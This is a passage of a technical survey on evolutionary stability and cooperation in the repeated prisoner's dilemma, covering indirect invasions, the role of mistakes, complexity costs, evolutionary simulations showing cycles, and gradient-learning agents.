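Clifton and Riché tried their algorithm against a single deviation, but an evolving population meets a long succession of new strategies. To be evolutionarily stable in Maynard Smith's sense, a strategy must resist all of them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma without mistakes, no strategy does, whether it cooperates or defects. Selten and Hammerstein made this point in 1984. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987), Boyd and Lorberbaum proved it for strategies that never randomise, and Lorberbaum extended the result to strategies in general in 1994.

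### Newcomers that selection cannot remove

For a pure strategy, the basic argument needs only one newcomer. Let two copies of strategy i play each other. They produce a single sequence of moves, and histories outside that sequence never occur. Now write a strategy j that copies i along the sequence but does something different after one of the histories that never occur. No pairing of i and j reaches that history, so

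V(i, i) = V(j, i) = V(i, j) = V(j, j).

To be evolutionarily stable against a strategy j, a strategy i must score strictly higher than j either when both play against i or when both play against j. Tit-for-tat (TFT) ties with unconditional cooperation (ALLC) in both comparisons, so TFT is not evolutionarily stable. Unconditional defection (ALLD) likewise ties with suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

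Since a tie is not a defeat, theorists also use a weaker condition. Strategy i is neutrally stable if, for every other strategy j,

either V(i, i) > V(j, i), or V(i, i) = V(j, i) and V(i, j) ≥ V(j, j).

Neutral stability is defined like evolutionary stability, except that the last inequality allows equality. TFT and ALLD are both neutrally stable at δ = 0.9, and Bendor and Swistak showed in 1995 that the repeated game has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies. García and van Veelen explain that, under the replicator dynamics, a population returns to an evolutionarily stable strategy after a small disturbance but only stays near a neutrally stable one.

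### How a harmless newcomer lets in a harmful one

Some neutrally stable strategies could still be safer than others, depending on which later invasions their neutral newcomers make possible. In *Robustness against indirect invasions*, van Veelen (2012) therefore proposed a condition weaker than evolutionary stability but stronger than neutral stability. A strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no chain of neutral newcomers can lead to a population in which another newcomer has an advantage.

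TFT fails this test. At δ = 0.9 and the standard payoffs, the player in each row earns the following per round:

| | Against TFT | Against ALLC | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| **ALLC** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **ALLD** | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |

The four-ninths threshold for ALLC follows from these payoffs. If ALLC's share is x, a lone defector earns 5x + 1.4(1 − x), which exceeds the 3 that everyone else earns when x is above 1.6/3.6 = 4/9, or about 44%.

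However, ALLD can enter the population more easily than it can take over. As ALLD spreads, it hurts ALLC more than TFT, so the share of players it can exploit shrinks. In the continuous-time replicator dynamics, ALLD takes over only if its share plus twice ALLC's share exceeds 16 times TFT's share. A handful of defectors can therefore take over only if ALLC already makes up more than eight-ninths (about 89%) of the population. If ALLC is at 50% when they arrive, ALLD rises to nearly 3% and then dies out, leaving ALLC at about 38%.

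ALLC can drift past either threshold by chance. A neutral mutant's chance of reaching m copies before dying out is 1/m, so in a population of 100, about one ALLC mutant in 45 spreads far enough for defectors to enter, and about one in 89 spreads far enough for defectors to take over. Any single mutant is unlikely to reach either threshold, but one is likely to do so eventually if the population keeps producing them.

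García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that, if δ is large enough, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a path out of this kind. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, explain why cooperative equilibria have one. The threat of punishment sustains cooperation, but in equilibrium nobody carries it out. A mutant that cannot punish is therefore neutral, and if it becomes common, another mutant can profit from its leniency.

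The theorem covers every deterministic rule that turns a history into a move, as well as finite mixtures of such rules. A longer memory or a more elaborate punishment does not help, because a mutant can lose those too. Graser and colleagues show that the result also holds when players can leave a partner and find another, since leaving is one more punishment that nobody uses in equilibrium. The option to leave also lets a newcomer defect in the first round and then find another partner, so no equilibrium with this option has everyone cooperating from the start of each partnership.

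Defection is no more secure than cooperation. At δ = 0.9, suspicious tit-for-tat can drift into an ALLD population because both earn 1. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner earns 2.7 against suspicious tit-for-tat and 0.81 against ALLD, so it has an advantage once suspicious tit-for-tat exceeds about 10% of the population. The theorem therefore predicts movement between equilibria in both directions, as simulations show, rather than a permanent collapse of cooperation. It doesn't determine how much of the time the population cooperates.

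### What mistakes change

All these arguments rely on histories that never occur. If players occasionally do the opposite of what they intend, every history occurs sometimes, and a mutant that behaves differently after any of them will usually earn a different payoff. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Robert Boyd used this fact to show that when players make mistakes, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if, after every possible history, it is a strictly better response to itself than any alternative. His two examples were ALLD and a modified version of tit-for-tat.

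TFT needs modifying because, when players make mistakes, ALLC earns more than TFT against a TFT partner, where the two would otherwise tie. If the partner defects by mistake, a patient player loses by retaliating, which ALLC never does. After the player's own mistaken defection, ALLC earns 2.70 per round at δ = 0.9, while TFT earns 2.37. Selection therefore favours ALLC in a TFT population, where it could otherwise spread only by drift.

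A stricter variant of WSLS does better. Both players cooperate until either defects, then both defect for two rounds and return to cooperation. If anyone cooperates during those two rounds, the count starts again. At δ = 0.9, play from the start of the punishment is worth 2.62 per round, so a player who defects during cooperation gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2.62 = 2.86, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating during the punishment also lowers a player's payoff, since it earns nothing that round and prolongs the punishment. Under WSLS, which has only one round of punishment, defecting during cooperation yields 3.02, slightly more than cooperating.

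This two-round rule remains its own unique best reply after every history as long as each player errs in fewer than about 14% of rounds, so neither player can gain by deviating from it. At an error rate of 1%, two players who use it still earn 2.92 per round. Selection also removes any single type of newcomer that is rare enough. Cooperation can therefore be fully stable by the definition used here, but only in a game with mistakes. In *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, Lorberbaum and colleagues likewise found that such strategies appear once players can err.

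### Whether mistakes favour cooperation

Boyd's result shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that it is likely, because ALLD is stable under the same conditions. Fudenberg and Maskin reached a stronger conclusion in 1990. Maskin (2009) explains it in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* with a population whose members alternate between cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next. If anybody breaks the pattern, they defect forever. With the standard payoffs, they average 2 per round. Without mistakes, no mutant can beat them, because any departure from the pattern brings permanent defection.

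With mistakes, the pattern eventually breaks by accident. A mutant could behave exactly like the residents until then, but cooperate once just after the break. If its partner does the same, it cooperates from then on, and otherwise it defects forever. Against a resident, the mutant loses at most one round's payoff, which doesn't affect its long-run average. Against another mutant, it earns almost 3 per round after the break, while a resident earns 1, so the mutant spreads. Any strategy that wastes payoffs can be invaded by a newcomer that uses the aftermath of a mistake to signal that it is willing to cooperate.

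Fudenberg and Maskin proved that when mistakes are rare and players are patient, evolutionarily stable play in the prisoner's dilemma must be almost fully cooperative, and that such stable strategies exist. For the payoffs Maskin uses (3, 2, 0 and −1), WSLS is one of them. Maskin's definition of evolutionary stability requires only that no mutant do better, so it allows ties and is closer to neutral stability. He can therefore call the alternating population evolutionarily stable in a game without mistakes, even though nothing in such a game is evolutionarily stable by Maynard Smith's definition.

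This result is compatible with Boyd's finding about ALLD because the two differ in how small they allow the invading group to be. If we ignore mistakes, TFT can invade ALLD when its initial share exceeds (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), which is 5.9% at δ = 0.9, 0.5% at δ = 0.99 and 0.05% at δ = 0.999. ALLD is stable in Boyd's sense because a small enough group of cooperators fails at any fixed δ. Fudenberg and Maskin's conclusion needs a group whose share stays fixed as δ rises, which can invade ALLD once the players are patient enough. Which result is more useful depends on whether newcomers arrive one at a time or in clusters.

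*The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* examines how large a disturbance a strategy can withstand. It identifies strategies that forgive defections and, when players are patient and mistakes are rare, have a uniformly large basin of attraction under the replicator dynamics, meaning that the population returns to them from a wide range of starting points.

In other games, stability favours efficient outcomes less strongly. Maskin gives an example in which a stable pair earns 2 each, although the players could earn 5 between them. Whoever deviates first receives 1 forever, while the other receives 4. This punishment already yields the largest possible total, so a newcomer cannot raise the total after a mistake. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent punishment hurts both players, so a newcomer can invade by recovering some of that loss.

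*Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that mistakes stabilise some conditionally cooperative strategies only if the ratio of benefit to cost is neither too low nor too high. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) finds that mistakes can also stabilise cooperation in larger groups. It considers players who contribute to a common pool if at least k others did so in the previous round. When k is below the number of other players, the group tolerates some defectors, so without mistakes a free rider can benefit from the pool without contributing. When cooperators sometimes defect by accident, the group can tolerate fewer deliberate defectors. The tolerant strategies then become evolutionarily stable if mistakes are rare enough and the game is likely enough to continue, though the proof compares them with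 a limited set of alternatives.

### Very rare mistakes and very large strategy sets

A strict advantage can be too small to protect a strategy from drift. In a population that uses the two-round punishment rule at δ = 0.9, an ALLC mutant loses payoff whenever a mistake starts a punishment, because its cooperation keeps restarting the count. The mutant earns 0.046 less per round than the residents, or about 1.5%, if players err once in 1,000 rounds, but only 0.0005 less if they err once in 100,000. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a mutant's proportional disadvantage is well below one divided by the population size. At the lower error rate, a population of 100 would therefore lose its punishers by drift much as if nobody erred.

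A rich strategy set makes this problem worse. Some mutants behave differently from the residents only after two mistakes close together, which happens about once in a million opportunities at an error rate of one in 1,000, and others only after three. The proof of stability still covers all these mutants because each does strictly worse than the residents, but no single minimum disadvantage applies to every mutant. In simulations, Graser and van Veelen (2024), in *Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with errors*, find that, as expected, selection acts only weakly on behavior after several errors, and the strategies that evolve often fail to make the best response there. At error rates near zero, cooperation first rises and then falls as errors become more common.

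Small strategy sets can hide this weakness. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) compared 26 simple strategies in a game where players take turns and sometimes make mistakes. When the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, the population settled on a cooperative alliance of strategies from 77% of random starting mixtures. The main strategy in the alliance, used by 83% of the population, defects once after a defection and then offers cooperation again. No strategy in the alliance is evolutionarily stable alone, but the alliance returns to its original proportions after a small disturbance. Zagorsky and colleagues attribute this stability partly to their restricted list of strategies.

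### When complexity has a cost

Keeping the ability to punish may itself lower a player's payoff. Economists often represent a strategy as a simple machine and count its internal states. ALLC and ALLD need one state each, while TFT needs a cooperating state and a retaliating state. Suppose each state reduces a player's payoff by a small amount k. Two TFT players who never err never use the retaliating state, so an ALLC mutant earns the same from the game but loses k instead of 2k. Selection then favors the mutant, which could otherwise spread only by neutral drift.

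Van Veelen and García (2012) prove in *In and out of equilibrium II* that with such costs, no strategy that cooperates in the first round is even neutrally stable. A cooperative strategy can survive only if it uses its punishment in ordinary play, which it does by defecting at the start. At the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, for example, a strategy can defect for two rounds, then cooperate, and start over if its partner defects. Two players who use it earn 2.62 per round instead of 3. This strategy is still open to indirect invasion by a mutant that has the same three states but keeps cooperating when its partner defects. The mutant is neutral because it has no cost advantage, but once it spreads, ALLD can exploit it.

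Always defecting (ALLD) is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in van Veelen and García's model. Suspicious tit-for-tat behaves identically in an ALLD population, but its second state reduces its payoff, so selection removes it. The strength of this selection depends on k, the size of the reduction. When k was small in their simulations, such mutants were almost neutral, and populations again moved between defection and various levels of cooperation.

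Binmore and Samuelson reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1992. In their model, players do not discount, and complexity only breaks ties between strategies with equal payoffs. A newcomer that tests its partner's willingness to cooperate therefore loses nothing on average against ALLD and gains when it meets its own kind. As a result, ALLD is not stable, and the machines that are stable cooperate in almost every round. The results differ because van Veelen and García fix the penalty for complexity and let newcomers be as rare as necessary, so the penalty outweighs the occasional gain from meeting another cooperator. Binmore and Samuelson make the penalty negligible relative to that gain.

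### Assumptions and substance

Most of the disagreement is therefore about assumptions. Boyd helped prove that no pure strategy is stable when players make no mistakes, then showed that some are stable when they do, and the two results are consistent. The substantive question is whether, in a given population, the penalty for no longer punishing outweighs chance. That depends on how often players err, how large the population is, and how often new strategies appear, none of which the theorems specify.

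A steady supply of defectors can also create such a penalty. In the payoff table above, each percentage point of ALLD in the population lowers an ALLC player's payoff by 0.009 per round relative to TFT. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found this effect in populations of 100 whose members respond only to the partner's last move. Cooperation was most common when 1% to 3% of strategy updates were random, because the resulting defectors kept GTFT ahead of ALLC. When mutations were very rare, defectors were usually absent and the population again drifted to ALLC. They also proved that a large population limited to ALLD, GTFT and ALLC spends virtually all its time at ALLD if mutations are rare enough.

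## Evolutionary simulations and the cycles they show

García and van Veelen proved that a population can evolve away from any equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma if players are patient enough. Researchers use computer simulations of evolution to study how long this takes and how much the population cooperates in the meantime.

### How an evolutionary simulation works

The simulation starts with a population of perhaps 100 or 1,000 agents, each with its own strategy. It pairs them at random, and each pair plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It then fills the next generation with copies of the current agents, choosing each parent with probability proportional to its payoff. If the average payoff is 2, an agent that earned 3 leaves 1.5 copies on average. A small fraction of the copies, say one in 10,000, mutate to a different strategy, and the new generation starts to play.

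In some versions the agents imitate one another instead of reproducing. Tkadlec and colleagues have an agent with payoff π compare itself with a randomly chosen role model whose payoff is π′. It adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(β(π − π′))),

where β measures the strength of selection. At their usual value of β = 10, an agent copies a role model that earns 0.1 more 73% of the time, and one that earns 0.1 less 27% of the time. Worse strategies can therefore spread by luck.

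Many researchers also assume that mutations are extremely rare. Each mutant then takes over or dies out before the next one appears, and researchers can use a formula to calculate its chance of taking over. This makes simulations many orders of magnitude faster, but it leaves out populations in which several strategies coexist for a long time.

The conclusion a simulation supports about cooperation can depend on how long it runs and which strategies it includes. A short run may end after cooperation emerges but before it collapses. If mutation produces only ALLC, TFT and ALLD, each equally often, two-thirds of the population will play cooperative strategies even without selection.

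### From fifty generations to endless cycles

Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, bred strategies with a genetic algorithm, a search method that recombines and mutates its best candidates. Each strategy was a list of 70 instructions. Sixty-four gave a move for each possible history of the last three rounds, and six supplied an imaginary history for the start of the game. There are about 10²¹ possible lists. Axelrod evolved populations of 20 strategies for 50 generations, in games of 151 rounds.

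The opponents in the first 40 runs were eight fixed programs that together represented the entries to a tournament TFT had won. Most runs produced strategies much like TFT, but in 11 the typical strategy did substantially better than TFT. These strategies defected in the first round, used the opponent's reaction to identify the one program they could exploit, and established mutual cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod doubted they would do well elsewhere, since an exploited strategy would become rarer in a population that could evolve.

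In ten further runs, the evolving strategies played one another. Cooperation fell at first, because few members of a random population reciprocate and defecting scores higher against those that don't. After 10 or 20 generations, strategies that reciprocated began to spread and cooperation recovered. Axelrod describes a single fall and recovery, although García and van Veelen count this study among the early reports of cycles. The runs lasted 50 generations, which was too few to show whether the recovery would last.

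Other early simulations were also too short to test whether cooperation would collapse after it emerged. García and van Veelen describe one from 1993 in which Fogel evolved 100 strategies with up to eight internal states, mostly for 200 generations. Cooperation emerged from a population of defectors. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations ran for up to 90,000 generations and showed cooperation repeatedly rising and collapsing. His players sometimes made mistakes, and mutations could also lengthen a strategy's memory, according to SFI Press, the Santa Fe Institute's publisher. The cycles continued even when strategies could remember up to five moves.

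Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied simpler strategies that cooperate with certain probabilities. In 1992 they considered strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. TFT helped cooperation get started in a mixed population, but the philosopher Patrick Grim notes that GTFT eventually won when players made errors. In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund let strategies respond to both players' last moves, and WSLS did better than TFT. García and van Veelen point out that defectors can still invade WSLS, so its success did not end the cycles either.

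In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that mixed populations of strategies with one round of memory could fluctuate forever. The level of cooperation rose and fell periodically in some cases and chaotically in others. Small, repeated invasions by mutants could set off such fluctuations in a population that would otherwise have settled down.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) reduced the cycle to three strategies, ALLD, TFT and ALLC, in a finite population where each could mutate into the others. They lowered TFT's payoff slightly because it is more complex. The population moved from ALLD to TFT, then to ALLC and back to ALLD. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, stress that this population spent nearly all its time near TFT, even though ALLD was a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that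 any player who alone switched from it would get a lower payoff.

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that, in a similar model with errors, a single TFT mutant in a population of 100 defectors has a 1.3% chance of taking over, slightly better than the 1% chance of a mutant with no advantage. ALLC then invades easily, and defectors soon invade ALLC.

### Cycles without luck

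In a finite population, chance helps to drive the cycle. Toupo and colleagues removed chance by modelling an infinitely large population at the standard payoffs. If a complexity cost is subtracted from TFT's payoff and there is no mutation, ALLD takes over. They then allowed mutation in one direction only, for example from TFT to ALLC. For some combinations of mutation rate and complexity cost, the population settled into a limit cycle, a repeating loop that it returns to after a small disturbance. This happened for each of the six possible directions of mutation, and the cycle always ran in the same order, from ALLD to TFT to ALLC.

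Such a population is dynamically stable in the unusual sense that the cycle persists while the level of cooperation keeps changing. The cycle may not be the only outcome. When TFT mutates into ALLC, under some conditions the population either cycles or ends up at ALLD, depending on where it starts. Under other conditions the cycle shrinks to a steady mixture with substantial cooperation, and with high enough costs and mutation rates only ALLD survives. Xu and Wang (2018), in *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory*, let all three strategies mutate into one another and likewise found one stable state, two stable states or a limit cycle, depending on the parameters.

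### Testing and tracing equilibria

García and van Veelen designed their 2018 study to check whether the population was in equilibrium before cooperation collapsed. A graph of rising and falling payoffs does not show this, because an agent might already have been able to gain by defecting, even though evolution had not yet produced that deviation.

The simulations represented strategies as finite automata, simple machines that economists also use to measure complexity. Each state specifies a move, the state to enter if the partner cooperates and the state to enter if the partner defects. A mutation could add a state, delete one, change a state's move or redirect one of its transitions. The number of states had no upper limit, and a series of mutations could turn any automaton into any other. The populations started as all ALLD, with δ = 0.75, one mutation per 10,000 offspring, and payoffs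 of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

To test whether a common strategy was a Nash equilibrium, an algorithm worked out the most that any opponent could earn against it. Let V(i) be the value of the rest of the game to an opponent who finds the automaton in state i. Then

V(i) = max over a of [π(a, i) + δV(i′)],

where a is the opponent's move, π(a, i) is the payoff it earns this round and i′ is the state it sends the automaton to. The algorithm starts with zero for every state and applies the formula repeatedly, which shrinks the largest error by at least a quarter each time when δ = 0.75. It ends with the best possible reply, plays that reply against the strategy, and compares the payoff with what the strategy earns against itself. If the two are equal, the strategy is a Nash equilibrium.

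TFT passes this test. If TFT is about to cooperate, an opponent that cooperates forever earns 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12 in total. An opponent that defects earns 4 in that round, and TFT defects in the next. The opponent's best option is then to cooperate, which earns 0 for one round but restores mutual cooperation, and is worth 0.75 × 12 = 9. Defecting is therefore worth 4 + 0.75 × 9 = 10.75, less than 12. ALLC fails because an opponent can earn 4 in every round by defecting against it, while ALLC earns 3 per round against itself.

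A second algorithm traced how populations moved between strategies. Mutants appear constantly and most soon vanish, so García and van Veelen described each population by the smallest set of strategies that together made up at least 90% of it. A population with 65% of one strategy, 30% of a second and 5% of a third counted as a mixture of the first two. A much higher threshold would have recorded every failed mutant as a transition, and a threshold of 50% would have hidden mixtures.

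The algorithm then compared payoffs at each step out of an equilibrium. If one or more neutral mutants spread and a mutant with an advantage followed, it counted the sequence as one indirect invasion. If a mutant with a disadvantage spread instead, it counted the exit as another kind of invasion.

Large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria. The true share may be even higher, because the test covers only populations dominated by a single strategy, and some mixtures may also have been equilibria. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Most of the other transitions happened when inferior mutants took over by chance, which becomes less likely as a population grows.

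When cooperation collapsed in these simulations, the population had usually been at an equilibrium, not just close to one. Agents typically had nothing to gain by deviating, but the population drifted away anyway. García and van Veelen conclude that cleverer strategies would not end the cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise.

### What sets the average level of cooperation

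If no state lasts, average cooperation depends on how quickly a population leaves defection and how long it then stays cooperative. The mutation rate affects both. Tkadlec and colleagues show this in a population of 100 agents limited to ALLD, GTFT and ALLC, where an agent loses 0.7 by cooperating and its partner gains 1.

| Share of strategy updates that are random | Typical population | Cooperation |
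|---|---|---|
| 100% | equal shares of all three | 57% |
| about 2.5% to 6% | mostly GTFT | about 90% |
| 0.4% or less | almost entirely ALLD | close to 0% |

Moderately common mutations supply the defectors that hold ALLC down. They also keep adding GTFT players to populations of defectors, and these players sometimes become numerous enough to spread. Tkadlec and colleagues confirmed ALLC's role by replacing it with a second copy of ALLD, after which cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate.

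More mutation does not always increase cooperation. At some rates between those in the first two rows of the table, mutation is so frequent that defecting earns the highest payoff, and cooperation is low. The best rates for cooperation also depend on the strategies available, and were 3% to 5% when agents could respond to both players' last moves. At these rates, populations cooperated even when the benefit of cooperation was less than twice its cost, a condition under which models with very rare mutations show little cooperation.

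Mutation also has strong effects in other models. Eriksson and Lindgren, in *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics*, report that in a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, mutation maintains cycles and steady states with significantly more cooperation than earlier studies had found. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that populations evolved towards either cooperation or defection, and that changing the mutation rate, the agents' replacement rate or their memory length could switch populations from one to the other.

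The outcome depends on which mutations can occur as well as how many. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) studied all eight deterministic strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. Each strategy has three instructions: what to do on the first move, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. When any strategy could mutate directly into any other, TFT was the most common over a wide range of selection strengths. When a mutation could change only one instruction, that range shrank sharply, and ALLD overtook TFT at much weaker selection.

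TFT differs from ALLD in two instructions, its first move and its response to cooperation, so ALLD cannot mutate directly into TFT in the second model. García and Traulsen note that Imhof and Nowak had also found less cooperation when mutants resembled their parents. Neither assumption about mutation is obviously right for every population, so a result that holds under only one of them is weak evidence about cooperation in general.

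When mutations are very rare, neutral strategies replace one another at the same rate whatever the population size. In a population of N agents, each neutral mutant has only a 1/N chance of taking over, but there are N agents that can mutate, so the two effects cancel. When mutations are more common, a large population nearly always contains a few defectors, which limit the spread of ALLC. At a mutation rate of 1%, Tkadlec and colleagues found substantial cooperation at low benefits mainly in populations of 50 or more.

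Longer games make it easier to escape from defection, because TFT then needs a smaller share of the population to earn more than ALLD. Errors can raise or lower cooperation. Graser and van Veelen saw cooperation first rise and then fall as errors became more common.

### Extortion and leaving as ways out of defection

Some memory-one strategies can force an unequal division of the gains from cooperation. For example, one such extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone and 0 after mutual defection. In a long game at the standard payoffs, its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times its partner's gain. Against an unconditional cooperator, the extortioner averages 3.73 per round and the cooperator averages 1.91.

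Extortion can help a population move away from defection. In the long run, an extortioner earns 1 per round against ALLD, the same as defectors earn against each other, so it can spread by drift. Two extortioners also earn only 1 each, because they cannot both gain three times as much as the other. An ALLC newcomer earns 1.91 against them, so it can invade. García and van Veelen describe extortionate strategies as catalysts of cooperation that are never a stable outcome of evolution.

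The option to leave a partner lets cooperators abandon defectors but also lets defectors escape punishment, so it could make cooperation easier or harder to sustain. Graser and colleagues evolved automata in populations of 100 with and without this option. Cooperation was 42% higher with the option, averaged over a wide range of benefits and continuation probabilities, and was not lower for any combination they tried. The percentage depends on the range they chose.

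Comparing two strategies shows why. Both defect in the first round with a new partner and cooperate from then on. If the partner defects after the first round, one strategy defects for the rest of the partnership and the other leaves. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and a pair continues with probability 0.8 after each round unless someone leaves, each strategy averages 1.6 per round when everyone uses it. Leaving is the weaker deterrent against a lone defector because it frees the defector to exploit new partners. The defector averages 1.33 per round against players who leave, but only 0.48 against players who punish by defecting.

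Once defectors are more common, leaving works better, because cooperators stay together and defectors looking for a new partner mostly find one another. In this example, the strategy that leaves outperforms ALLD whenever it makes up more than about 5% of the population, while the strategy that punishes by defecting needs 12.5%.

Leaving therefore makes cooperation more resistant to defectors that arrive while some punishers remain. If mutations are so rare that players who have lost the ability to punish take over before defectors arrive, both strategies are equally vulnerable. In either case, cooperation eventually collapses.

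Populations also escaped full defection sooner when agents could leave their partners. A mutant that defects and then leaves does as well as the defectors around it, so it can become common by drift. A second mutant can then do better by defecting once and cooperating with any partner who stays. Agents that defect and leave are gone before it can cooperate with them, so it loses nothing to them, and it gains when it meets its own kind. Unlike other routes out of defection, this one requires no minimum continuation probability.

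### Which results carry over to real learners

Adding the option to leave changes the strategy set, and a modeller could easily add only the strategies that help cooperation. In 2025, García and Traulsen set out three principles to avoid this. A model should include every strategy that is as simple to carry out as the ones of interest, specify who can do what to whom, and connect to observed behaviour.

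In one example game, people can contribute to a shared pot or stay out for a fixed payoff. If only contributors can punish and only defectors can be punished, the model has four strategies and predicts a good deal of cooperation. If anyone can punish anyone, including those who stay out, it has 24 strategies and cooperation collapses. If those who stay out can neither punish nor be punished, it has nine strategies and again predicts a good deal of cooperation.

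Simulations can therefore show that cooperation can emerge under stated rules, and what destroys it. They are less informative about how long it would last among real learners, because a generation has no fixed equivalent in a person's or a program's experience. Tkadlec and colleagues note that experiments suggest people explore at random far more than the rare-mutation models assume, so the stabilising effect of mutation may be more relevant to people than the predicted drift into ALLC.

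The agents in these models also do not learn individually. The population changes because successful strategies get more copies. This resembles imitation, or selection among language-model agents, more than a program adjusting its own rule. Such a program usually moves to strategies close to its current one. García and Traulsen's work on mutation suggests that this difference alone could change how much cooperation evolves.

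According to a 2025 paper, mechanisms that make cooperation advantageous should work however agents learn, provided that all the agents learn in the same way. Designing one agent to cooperate safely with unfamiliar agents is harder, because a deployed agent may meet programs whose designers never disclose how they work, whereas newcomers to a simulated population come from a set the modeller defined.

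## Agents that learn by gradient ascent

Two selfish agents that adjust their own strategies by gradient ascent, instead of copying successful ones, usually end up defecting against each other.

### Why selfish pairs drift into defection

Suppose A and B play a very long game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. B cooperates with probability p after A cooperates and with probability q after A defects, so q measures B's forgiveness. The difference r = p − q is B's reciprocity, which is 1 for TFT and 0 for both ALLC and ALLD. If A cooperates in a fraction x of all rounds, B cooperates in a fraction q + rx, and A's payoff per round is

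V = b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

Cooperating more therefore pays only if r exceeds Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold of c/b. (If A discounts the future, B's response comes a round too late to count in full, and the threshold rises to c/(δb).)

Few partners are reciprocal enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If b is twice c, the threshold is 1/2, and a partner with random values of p and q exceeds it with probability 1/8. Both members of a random pair exceed it with probability 1/64. When both are below it, each lowers its p and q, and the pair moves towards ALLD. A could stop this by becoming reciprocal enough that B gains by cooperating. But a selfish gradient learner calculates its payoff as if B's strategy were fixed, so it ignores the benefit of getting B to cooperate.

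Pairs that cooperate equally at the start can end up differently. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) point out in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* that two ALLC learners move to mutual defection, while two TFT learners keep cooperating. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 pairs of selfish learners with random memory-one strategies and b = 2c. The learners tried small random changes and kept those that raised their own payoff. About 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection.

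### Learning at different speeds

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a population of 2,500 gradient learners, with b = 1 and c = 1/2. Each agent started with random values of p and q between 0.001 and 0.999, limits that work like a small error rate. In every learning step, each agent played all the others and moved along the gradient of its average payoff. In one simulation, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, so the average was also 0.2.

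The population with equal rates ended at ALLD, with payoffs near zero. The population with varied rates approached GTFT, which at these payoffs means almost always returning cooperation and forgiving about half of all defections. Its members earned nearly 0.5 per round, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin divide the path to GTFT into four stages, and the equal-rate population completed only the first two.

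In the first stage, forgiveness (q) collapses. Most agents in a random population have a reciprocity below 1/2, so every agent initially gains by lowering both p and q. Fast learners soon come close to ALLD. Slow learners that started with a high p have barely changed by the time defectors dominate. From then on, an agent's q falls about 999 times as fast as its p, because p matters only after a partner cooperates and defectors hardly ever do. The slow learners therefore lose their forgiveness but keep most of their p.

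In the second stage, every agent has the minimum forgiveness of 0.001, and only p changes, mostly very slowly. The equal-rate population starts this stage with a higher average p. The varied-rate population has more defectors, but it also has some agents with a much higher p than any in the other population, and these strong reciprocators lead it to GTFT while the equal-rate population goes to ALLD. Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed this by changing the learning rates at the start of this stage. The varied-rate population still reached GTFT when they gave all its members the same, sufficiently low rate, and the equal-rate population still reached ALLD when they gave its members varied rates.

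In the third stage, the reciprocators make cooperation beneficial for others, and p rises throughout the population. Agents near TFT also start to forgive, because their partners now return enough cooperation to make forgiving worthwhile. By step 5,800 every agent had a p of 0.999, and average forgiveness was 0.41.

In the last stage, the population moves slowly towards GTFT, where forgiveness is 0.499. As average forgiveness approaches one half, a few very forgiving agents gain by defecting more, and the rest respond by forgiving less. After 25,000 steps, one agent was still exploiting the others. Wolfe and Plotkin then followed a weighted sample of 125 agents for ten billion more steps, with learning rates a hundred times higher. The sample came very close to GTFT but did not reach it.

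### What the two theorems prove

Theorem 1 concerns the second stage, when all agents have minimum forgiveness. Let s be an agent's reciprocity and take the population average of

(bs − c)(1 + s).

Agents above the threshold c/b add to this average and agents below it subtract from it. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if the average is positive and forgiveness stays at its minimum, every agent's p rises until the whole population plays TFT. The average has the same sign as the gradient of an ALLD player. More reciprocal agents give more weight to reciprocal opponents, so if an ALLD player gains by raising p, every agent does. Each step then increases the average. In a population of only TFT and ALLD players, the average is positive only if the TFT share is above c/(2b − c), which is about one third when c/b is 1/2.

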